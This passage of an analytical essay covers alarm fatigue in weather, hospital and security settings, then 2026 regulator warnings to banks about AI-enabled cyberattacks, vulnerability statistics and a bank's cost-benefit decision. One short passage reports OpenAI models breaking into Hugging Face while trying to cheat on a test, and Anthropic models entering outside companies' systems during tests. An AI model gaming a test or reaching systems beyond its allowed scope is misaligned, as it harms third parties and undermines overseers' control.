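The experiment's participants were students playing for a few dollars rather than residents deciding whether to leave home, and the false alarm ratio ranged only from 53% to 68%. The experiment is still the best evidence here that false alarms cause worse decisions, because the researchers set the number of alarms themselves. It also suggests that an issuer gains more from explaining how likely the event is than from slightly reducing false alarms.

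### Hospital monitors

Hospital staff hear alarms far more often than people in tornado zones do. *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014) covers every alarm from the monitors of 461 intensive care patients over 31 days. Each bed averaged 187 audible alarms a day, or about one every eight minutes. Specialist nurses checked 12,671 alarms that had signaled an abnormal heart rhythm and judged 88.8% false. Even correct alarms often needed no action. Of 168 correct alarms for a dangerously fast rhythm, 93% were for episodes too short to treat.

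Alarm fatigue is a real danger. Drew and colleagues describe a patient who died in 2010 after repeated alarms for a low heart rate that nobody on the ward remembered hearing. But their own study counted alarms and did not measure how staff responded.

In *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025) analysed 396,011 alarms recorded over two months in three Swedish emergency departments. Staff confirmed the most serious alarms after a median of 11 seconds and less serious ones after 132 seconds. When there were 100 more alarms an hour, staff took less than one second longer to confirm the most serious alarms, but about 21 seconds longer to confirm the others.

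Staff under pressure let the minor alarms wait and still reached the serious ones quickly, which looks more like sensible triage than numbness. The hours with the most alarms were presumably also the busiest, so part of the delay may come from the workload rather than the alarms. Johansson and colleagues also couldn't tell which alarms were false. But some staff described the cry-wolf effect in interviews, and a nurse with eight years' experience used the phrase "the boy who cried wolf".

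*Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* notes that researchers have not established how strongly the number of alarms in hospitals affects alarm fatigue, or agreed on how to measure it. Attempts to reduce alarm fatigue don't always work. In *Alarm fatigue mitigation through nurse empowerment*, a before-and-after study of two intensive care units, average response times were no faster after the intervention.

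### Security analysts

Large organisations run security operations centres, where analysts review alarms from software that looks for intruders. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, surveyed 20 people who worked in such centres and interviewed 21 people from seven centres. In the survey, 14 of the 20 agreed that their tools frequently raised false alarms. The 99% in the title is one analyst's estimate. Alahmadi and colleagues also cite a study in which analysts did not see false alarms as a significant problem.

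Part of the contradiction comes from the definition. Many of the alarms that analysts dismiss are what one analyst called "benign triggers", meaning that the software correctly detected what it was set to find, but the activity was legitimate. One company's software, for example, kept reporting outdated versions of Java that the company already knew about. Other alarms come from rules that ignore context. A shop that sold a "drop table", apparently a folding side table, set off an alarm with every sale because the same words appear in a common attack on databases.

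The distinction matters because a tool that reports attacks that never happened needs better detection, while one that reports harmless activity needs more information about the business. Likewise, a correct advisory about a product that a bank doesn't use is a benign trigger for that bank and is no reason to doubt the agency that sent it.

The interviews also show how incentives produce false alarms. Analysts who monitor other companies' networks told Alahmadi and colleagues that they passed on almost anything suspicious because they feared looking incompetent or incurring fines. They would get the blame for a missed threat, while the customer would have to investigate a false alarm. A government agency that issues warnings is in much the same position.

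In the 2013 Target theft, the company's software detected the malware and its team in Bangalore passed the alarm to colleagues in Minneapolis, who did nothing. Alahmadi and colleagues suggest that the team may have been sceptical of the new tool. That is plausible, but interviews and one famous case can't show how often false alarms lead analysts to miss an attack.

### When false alarms do most damage

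These settings differ most clearly in how often warnings arrive. Each nurse in the two busier Swedish departments faced 17 or 18 alarms an hour, while the average county in the survey by Lim and colleagues had about 12 tornado warnings in five years. People who get two or three warnings a year can consider each one, but at 18 an hour they have to ignore or postpone some, however much they trust the source.

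It also matters whether the people who respond to false alarms are the ones a missed threat would harm. A family that shelters needlessly loses a few minutes, but ignoring a real warning could kill them, so they have good reason to keep responding. When Lim and colleagues asked people how they felt after a false alarm, relief and gratitude rose sharply and anger did not. An analyst who checks a false alarm loses working time, but a missed attack mostly harms the employer or a customer.

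Explaining false alarms may help too, though the evidence is thinner. LeClerc cites research on driver warning systems in which people tolerated false alarms better if they could recognise the cause. Nobody tells the public that a tornado warning was false, or why. Trainor and colleagues found that 35% of their respondents defined a false alarm as a warning without good reason, and a few thought forecasters had lied to them.

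The harm done by a false warning about AI depends on who receives it. A bank's board may see two or three such warnings a year, so one that comes to nothing probably does little harm. The bank's security staff receive the same warning among hundreds of alerts about software flaws, and each unnecessary alert takes time from the rest. An agency should therefore worry less about giving executives a false alarm than about overloading the staff who have to respond.

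### The colour-coded terrorism alerts

In March 2002, six months after the attacks of 11 September, the US government introduced a terrorism alert scale with five colours, from green (low) through blue, yellow and orange to red (severe). The national level never fell below yellow. The government raised it to orange several times, usually without telling the public much about the threat or what to do differently. In August 2006 it raised the level to red for flights from Britain, after police there uncovered a plot to bomb airliners. It soon lowered that alert but kept air travel at orange until it abolished the scale in 2011.

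The scale had several grades, but nothing forced officials to lower the alert level. An official who moved the country to green would have been blamed for any attack that followed, while leaving it at yellow carried no such risk. An alert level that never changes gives people no information. The "Shields Up" campaign of 2022 had the same weakness because it had no end date.

The National Terrorism Advisory System replaced the colour-coded system in April 2011. It had two levels, "elevated" for a credible threat and "imminent" for one that was also specific and about to happen. Each alert was to include a description of the threat and steps people could take, and to expire on a stated date unless officials extended it. The expiry dates removed the old system's main defect, because officials now had to decide to keep an alert in force.

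The new system had the opposite problem. By late 2015 the government had not issued a single alert, even for the Boston Marathon bombing in 2013. Officials then added a third category with a lower threshold, the bulletin, for general trends. For more than two years they replaced each expiring bulletin with a new one, so an expiry date makes officials reconsider a warning but doesn't make them end it. Because the government issued no alerts for more than four years, the switch to the new system can't show whether people respond better to specific alerts.

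### Rules for issuing alerts

1. Use graded levels, and attach a different action to each. The Swedish staff protected their response to the most serious alarms because they could tell them apart from the rest. The colours show that grades alone are not enough, since most people had nothing different to do at orange than at yellow.

2. State the probability and the confidence behind it, together with the recommended action. This rule has the best experimental support, from the road-salt study. But in an earlier version of that experiment, students who saw a probability of roughly 17–23% salted less often than those who saw only a temperature, although salting was the better choice. An issuer who warns of an unlikely disaster should therefore add why a small probability is enough to justify acting, for example by giving the break-even probability.

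3. Set an expiry date. The evidence for this is mostly the failure of the colours. Black and Ashley (2011) describe research in which tornado deaths fell most with 10–15 minutes' notice and rose with much longer notice, possibly because people decide that a warning was false if no tornado soon appears. If that is the reason, telling people how long the danger lasts should help, but the research did not test it.

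4. After a false alarm, explain what happened. The issuer should say whether the evidence was wrong, the threat changed course or the response may have prevented it. The studies of drivers and of public beliefs about tornado warnings support this, but neither tested whether an explanation restores people's response to the next warning.

5. Cap the number of top-level alerts. Suppose staff can check only 34 of the monitoring service's warnings. At the middle threshold the service sends 116, and staff who check 34 at random will find about five attacks. At the high threshold it sends about 34 in total, and they will find 14 with the same amount of work. The cap should be a budget that an issuer can exceed by giving reasons, because a fixed limit could suppress a real warning in a bad month.

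6. Publish a record of outcomes. The US National Weather Service counts hits, misses and false alarms, and without those counts nobody could have done the tornado studies. No comparable record exists for warnings about AI. Like the count of seven past warnings, it would need a category for undecidable cases. Publishing a high false alarm ratio might cost some trust, but Lim and colleagues found no sign that people who thought false alarms were common took less action.

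### Rules for receiving them

If the issuer of a warning does not give it a level and a review date, the organisation receiving it can do so. The organisation can also keep its own count of which sources were right. It should record false alarms, benign triggers and threats it may have averted separately, because only false alarms are a reason to trust a source less.

An institution should also compare the number of alerts with the hours staff have to check them. If staff can't check them all, a manager should decide openly which ones they may skip, as CISA's patching directive does for software flaws. Otherwise tired staff will make that choice one alert at a time, and nobody will know which warnings they ignored.

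## The 2026 warnings about AI and cyberattacks, followed through

After Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, financial authorities warned banks about AI-enabled attacks for the rest of the year. The warnings included many instructions but few numbers. Researchers have since published data on how many software flaws were disclosed and how many were exploited, so banks can now compare the warnings with some early results.

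### What the authorities asked for

On 7 April, the day of Anthropic's announcement, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell called in the heads of several of the largest American banks, including Citigroup, Bank of America and Goldman Sachs. According to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026), they wanted to make sure the banks knew about the risks from Mythos and similar models and were taking precautions. Bloomberg relied on anonymous sources, but White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett confirmed the meeting on television, as Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026) reported.

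The public evidence came from Anthropic, and none of its examples specifically concerned a financial institution. *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings* (Yale Journal on Regulation, 2026) describes the meeting as a private briefing for five banks. A smaller bank could conclude that officials took Anthropic's claim seriously but couldn't tell whether they had checked it.

In May, the Bank of England, the Financial Conduct Authority and the UK Treasury urged firms in writing to improve how they prevent, detect, contain and respond to attacks. They also encouraged firms to use automated defences that can react as fast as an AI attacker, and to monitor suppliers and open-source software more closely, according to Digital Watch's *UK financial regulators highlight operational risks linked to frontier AI*. In November, the Bank of England said it would include frontier AI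 threats in its 2027 test of how well firms keep services running, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026). The Bank is also preparing an exercise in which authorities coordinate their response to several cyber incidents at once.

The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which monitors threats to the EU's financial system as a whole, adopted a formal warning on 25 June and published it on 7 July. The *Warning on systemic cyber risks stemming from frontier artificial intelligence models* (2026) asks firms to review their defences thoroughly and asks supervisors to make sure that boards are committed and have planned their responses. It says that frontier models increase the probability and severity of incidents, but gives no figure for either. It also recognises that if too many critical patches arrive at once, a bank may have to choose between staying exposed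 and installing patches with less testing, which could cause outages.

In a letter dated the same day, *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats* (Buch, 2026), the European Central Bank (ECB) told the heads of the banks it supervises directly to submit an action plan by 31 October. In the short term, the banks were to patch faster, improve their monitoring and check their suppliers. Longer-term tasks included replacing old systems and improving recovery. Buch, who chairs the ECB's supervisory board, wrote that the new models "do not introduce entirely new risks" but greatly increase the speed and scale of existing ones. She also postponed the ECB's annual questionnaire on IT risk from September to February to free up staff. Postponing other work may have helped overstretched security teams as much as any of the advice, but few of the other authorities told banks what they could put off.

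Staff at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, offered the most numbers. Their July bulletin, *A Mythos moment?* (Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues, 2026), recommended that firms quickly adopt frontier models to find and fix flaws in their own software. They also wanted authorities to coordinate the search, because a firm that finds a flaw in widely shared code gets only part of the benefit. Their evidence included official tests of the models and a rise in critical flaws from about 10 a day in 2022–25 to almost 20 a day after 1 April.

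Aldasoro and colleagues estimated that each attempt at a full attack would cost $5,000–$10,000 in computing with Mythos Preview and as little as $50–$100 with the cheapest models. Mythos Preview took over AISI's simulated network, which had no defenders, in only 3 of 10 attempts, so each success would cost about $17,000–$33,000. They report no test in which the cheapest models succeeded.

The last of the main warnings came from the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which monitors risks to global markets. Its chair, Andrew Bailey, who is also governor of the Bank of England, wrote to G20 finance ministers and central bank governors in a letter dated 28 August. According to *Financial Stability Board Sounds the Alarm Over Frontier AI Risks* (Muncaster, 2026), he warned that frontier AI might greatly change the speed, reach and cost of cyberattacks, which could shake confidence across markets.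 He asked firms to prepare for disruption at several firms or suppliers at once, and to be able to rebuild critical systems on empty machines. The FSB (2026) also wanted governments to support the safe release of new models worldwide.

### Many warnings, few sources

Half a dozen authorities issued these warnings, but most of them relied on the same evidence. In May, Bailey asked Anthropic to brief the FSB's members, according to National Technology News' *Global regulators seek Anthropic briefing over AI cyber threats*. The BIS staff and the ESRB both drew on AISI's tests. Buch's letter referred banks to the ESRB's warning and the Five Eyes statement. A bank that received all of these warnings should therefore count the developers' reports and AISI's tests as its main evidence of capability, however many authorities repeat them.

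In its warning, the ESRB says that frontier models can carry out "fully automated cyber-attacks on complex systems". Its supporting report, *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026), is more cautious. There the ESRB explains in a footnote that this doesn't mean the entire chain of an attack is fully autonomous, and acknowledges in another that there are "limited data on the real-world application" of such models. It also describes three scenarios, ending in disruption of the whole financial system, but says it isn't implying anything about how likely they are.

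Stronger evidence of capability came in late July, after most of these documents. OpenAI reported that two of its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a test. Anthropic then reported that its models had also got into outside companies' systems during tests. These incidents showed that models could break into real organisations as well as simulated ones. They involved no criminals, so they provide little evidence of how often attackers would try the same thing.

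### The flood of disclosed flaws

Epoch AI (2026) counts the flaws that 21 notable organisations, such as Microsoft, Google and Linux, publish in the main public catalogue. Its first count for June was about 1,500 flaws of high or critical severity, more than 3.5 times the previous monthly record, according to The Decoder's *Security vulnerability reports have exploded since AI models started hunting for bugs* (2026). The counts change because people often rescore and amend records after publication. Epoch AI (2026) later raised the June count to about 1,550 and the old record from roughly 440 to roughly 490, so June's total was just over three times the old record. July's total was about 2,500, or five times the old record.

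The growth continued into the autumn. The figures below, from Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026), are larger because they cover every organisation that reports flaws.

| Month | High and critical flaws | All flaws |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 1,718 | 4,235 |
| March 2026 | 2,926 | 5,923 |
| June 2026 | 4,125 | 7,815 |
| August 2026 | 7,045 | 12,252 |
| October 2026 | 8,491 | 17,004 |

November's disclosures had passed 12,000 by the 21st, about October's pace. Critical flaws averaged 52 a day in October, compared with the almost 20 a day that had worried the BIS staff in the spring.

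A rise this steep is hard to explain without AI, but the counts don't show how much AI contributed. Epoch AI points out that more people may be looking for flaws. Changes in reporting can also raise the counts, as when Linux began assigning its own catalogue numbers in 2024 and added thousands of entries for bugs it had already fixed. Anthropic's partners were also using Mythos Preview before the April announcement, so the March figure is not a clean baseline.

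The counts are an even weaker measure of danger. The flaws existed before anyone reported them, and once a bank installs the fix for a flaw, that flaw is less dangerous to it than one that only a criminal knows about. Banks that patch promptly could therefore become safer as the count rises, but those that patch slowly could become less safe, because attackers can learn from each published fix where to look.

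The number of flaws is also a poor measure of the work needed to fix them. *Microsoft June 2026 Patch Tuesday* (Ullrich, 2026) reports 204 flaws in Microsoft's monthly release, plus 360 in the code that its Edge browser shares with Chrome. A bank can fix all 360 by updating the browser, but fixing a single flaw in an old payment system might take weeks of testing.

### How many flaws attackers used

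Garrity (2026), in *VulnCheck State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, looked at what attackers did with the flaws. VulnCheck, a security company, keeps a list of known exploited vulnerabilities that is longer than CISA's. The company added 495 flaws to its list in the first half of 2026.

| Measure | Earlier | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| New exploited flaws as a share of flaws published | 2.7% (late 2023, the peak) | 1.4% |
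| Exploited on or before the day of publication | 28.9% (2025) | 23.4% |
| Median time from publication to known exploitation | 120 days (2025) | 80 days |
| Flaws exploited within 31 days of publication | 196 (2024), 194 (2025) | About 200 |

Garrity also identified 1,061 flaws found with AI's help. Attackers had used 14 of them (1.3%), close to the general rate. Garrity concluded that AI-discovered flaws are not inherently more likely to attract attackers and that the evidence so far did not justify the hype, though the risk was not imaginary.

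The 1.3% figure is imprecise because it rests on only 14 cases, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.8% to 2.2%. It is also hard to compare with the general rate, which counts all flaws that joined the list in those six months, including some published years earlier. Of the roughly 35,000 flaws published in the first half of the year, attackers used about 200, or 0.6%, within a month of publication. The 1.3% looks high next to that rate, but this comparison is not fair either, because some of the AI-discovered flaws had been public for longer than a month.

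More importantly, the 1,061 flaws are only those that researchers found and reported. They exclude any flaw that a criminal finds with AI and keeps secret, and any attack in which AI helps exploit a flaw that a person discovered. Garrity's figure can show whether the flaws defenders find are unusually dangerous, but the authorities were mainly worried about what attackers would do with the same tools.

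Attackers can also exploit more flaws even if the share they exploit stays the same. If they exploited 1.4% of the flaws published in October, that would be about 240, compared with about 80 of those published in March. Exploitation had not grown in proportion to publication by the summer. Compared with the previous six months, the number of flaws published rose by 45%, while the number newly known to be exploited rose by only 10%.

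The fall in the median from 120 to 80 days does not establish that attackers are getting faster, though they may be. The number of flaws exploited in the first month barely changed, and the share exploited by the day of publication fell. The median can also fall because more of the flaws in circulation are new. Either way, a bank should not treat 80 days as the time it has to install a patch, because for almost a quarter of the exploited flaws it had no time.

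Garrity cautions that the 2026 figures will grow, because evidence of an attack often appears months or years after a flaw is published. The typical exploited flaw takes 80 days to get onto the list, and a flaw published in June had at most 30 before the half-year ended. The data therefore cover very little of what attackers did with the flaws published in June, and none of what they did with the much larger numbers published since. The best later evidence is a remark in The Record's *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’* that nobody had observed widespread exploitation of the newly disclosed flaws by the end of August.

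VulnCheck sells help with deciding which flaws to fix first, so it gains if customers believe that most flaws can wait. But its figures on Anthropic are specific enough to check. Garrity could trace 126 of Anthropic's 23,019 claimed findings to published flaws and one to a real attack. He also found that Anthropic had not updated its public ledger of findings since launching it in May, although more than 150 findings had passed their disclosure deadlines. In April, readers had good reason to accept some secrecy while developers wrote patches, but that reason weakens as more deadlines pass.

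### October's urgent patches

By October, 274 high or critical flaws were coming out every day, and security teams had to decide what counted as urgent. Emergency patches came out that month for Brotli, which compresses web pages, and PHP, a programming language that runs many websites. There were confirmed attacks and fears of mass exploitation, but also complaints that everything was now labeled urgent.

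The complaints were reasonable, since a label that applies to everything can't help anyone choose. But the confirmed attacks were a good reason to act quickly on any affected system that outsiders could reach. The four questions in CISA's June directive help separate what people know from what they fear. The bank can answer one of them from a confirmed attack and the one about exposure by checking its own systems, but it can't answer any of them from a fear of mass exploitation.

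Recorded Future's *June 2026 CVE Landscape* (2026) identified 60 flaws that deserved priority in June, 23 of them on CISA's list. Recorded Future sells this kind of advice too, but its selection is less than 1% of the flaws published that month. The count was still 49% higher than in May, so even a bank that dealt only with these priority flaws had more to do.

### The Binance theft

In late October, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The FBI blamed North Korea, according to The Record's *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (2026). Futurism reported that Binance's investigation found the hackers had prepared for months and hijacked an AI tool. Anyone looking for proof of the year's warnings could cite this theft, since it involved a huge loss, a hostile state and an AI system.

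The security executive Ori Segal drew a different lesson, telling the Jerusalem Post that the only new element in the theft was Binance's own AI tool and that the other steps needed no AI (*Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, 2026). If Segal is right, the theft has little to do with the authorities' warnings about attackers using powerful models to find and exploit flaws.

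How much of the $6.3 billion should count as harm from AI depends on what would have happened without the tool. The answer may be close to zero if the thieves would have found another way in, or it could be the whole amount if the tool was the only route. Investigators can establish what the thieves did, but not what they would have done otherwise. The MIT Sloan working paper on ransomware made a similar mistake when it counted every attack by a group that had used AI as an AI-driven attack. Filing the Binance theft under "AI" in a database would repeat the mistake on a much larger scale, because this one case would outweigh thousands of ordinary ones.

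A bank can still learn something about its own exposure from the theft. Garrity counted 28 exploited flaws in AI products in the first half of 2026, and these products often have access to sensitive data. A bank that had prepared only for attackers who use AI might have overlooked the risk from AI products it had installed.

### The example bank's decision in June

Judging the example bank's decision fairly means considering only what the bank could have known at the end of June. By then it had the Five Eyes statement, AISI's first tests, and Epoch AI's finding that severe flaws had risen well above their 2025 level in April and May. It did not have the ESRB's warning, the Hugging Face incident or VulnCheck's report.

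The claim had strong evidence about what AI could do, weak evidence about whether criminals would use it against banks, and no evidence about the size of the loss. The bank could check its own exposure.

Based on past warnings, the bank's own risk of serious harm was 2–19%. If better AI had doubled the odds that such a warning comes true, the highest estimate of the chance of serious harm somewhere would rise from 57% to 73%. Up to 34% of organisations would suffer that harm, so the bank's range would become 4–25%. The bank's three-step estimate was 4%. A working figure of 10% was defensible, as long as the decision didn't depend on it.

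Faster patching is the weak part of the general package, because it costs $1 million and adds an expected $0.5 million a year in outages. Suppose the bank instead sped up patching only for exposed systems. This would cost $0.4 million, save $0.15 million in ordinary breaches, avert $7 million of the loss from an AI-enabled attack and add $0.1 million in expected outages. For the targeted package, the table uses a 50% chance that an attack takes the expected form, because the June warnings described no particular attack.

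| Expected net benefit, $ million | Attack probability 4% | 10% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access control and backups only | 0.7 | 1.3 | 2.8 |
| The same, plus faster patching of exposed systems | 0.6 | 1.7 | 4.2 |
| The same, plus faster patching of everything | −0.2 | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| Targeted package only | −2.3 | −1.2 | 1.5 |

The bank should have bought the second option, for $1.4 million. It is the best choice if the probability of an attack is 10% or 25%, and within $0.1 million of the best at 4%. Patching everything faster is better only above about 32%. A bank that refused to name any probability could still have bought access control and backups, which pay for themselves even without an attack.

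The bank had almost nothing to gain by waiting, because the second option would cost it a net $50,000 if no attack came. A study of whether an attack was coming would not have changed the bank's purchase unless it was far more accurate than any study is likely to be.

Paying $0.3 million to have the targeted package designed, with the right to install it later, would have gained the bank only about $35,000 on average, even if the trigger for installing it gave enough notice of 80% of attacks. A slightly worse trigger would have meant a loss, so the bank should have waited to buy this option until someone described a specific attack. The exception was the call-back rule for large payments, which costs very little.

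**The triggers.** The bank should have written down three observations that would reopen the decision, with a named person watching for each:

- a similar bank confirms an AI-run intrusion;
- a downloadable model matches Mythos Preview on published tests;
- the security team misses its deadlines for exposed systems two months in a row.

It should also have set a review for the end of December, whatever happened.

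### Which later facts should have changed the plan

The July incidents gave the bank a reason to raise its three-step estimate, because they showed that models could get into real companies. If the bank raised the chance that an attack on it would succeed from 25% to 35%, its estimate would rise from 4% to 5.6%. Faster patching of exposed systems breaks even at 5%, so a bank that had trusted its own estimate and bought only access control and backups in June should have added faster patching in July.

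The second trigger was probably met, or nearly met, in October, because the downloadable GLM-5.3 had by then caught up with the best closed models of March or April, about when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. If the bank then treated it as certain that criminals had the capability, its estimate would rise again, to 7%. That would justify reviewing the plan again but not buying anything more, since 7% is still far below 32%.

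The surge in disclosed flaws mattered more for the plan's cost than for the probability of an attack. If the work of patching exposed systems had tripled along with the number of flaws, its cost would have risen from $0.4 million to $1.2 million, and its break-even probability from 5% to about 16%. The bank would then have needed a stricter definition of urgent. But one update often fixes many flaws, so the bank should have measured its staff's hours instead of assuming they had tripled.

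VulnCheck's report supported the decision not to patch everything faster, because the number of flaws exploited in the first month had not grown. It also gave the bank a reason to spend any extra money on backups and on disconnecting systems, because patching can't stop an attack that comes before the patch, and almost a quarter of exploited flaws were already being exploited by the day they were published.

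The Binance theft should have led the bank to include its own AI tools in its access reviews and check how much money or data each tool could reach. This would have taken some staff time but no new package. The theft was a poor reason to raise the estimated loss above $40 million, because a cryptocurrency exchange can lose billions in transfers that nobody can reverse, while a bank can often recall or block a payment.

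The authorities' later requests changed the bank's obligations more than its risk. A bank under the ECB's direct supervision had to submit a plan by 31 October, but the June purchase already covered most of what Buch asked for. A British bank now has a reason to rehearse its recovery before the 2027 test. More pressure may follow. On 3 December, *European regulators warned financial firms face AI cyber crisis* (Clancy, 2026) reported calls for authorities to find "quick and dirty" answers and to act on poor patching by big technology companies. Acting on poor patching is the more promising request, because a bank can't fix its suppliers' software.

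If the bank reaches the December review without an attack, some directors will ask why it spent the money. Six months without an attack is very weak evidence that the threat was exaggerated. Suppose the bank thought in June that its annual risk was equally likely to be 2% or 19%, an average of 10.5%. Six months without an attack would lower that average only to about 10.1%. An attack in July would not have proved the purchase right either, because the decision would have been just as sound if the attackers had chosen another target.
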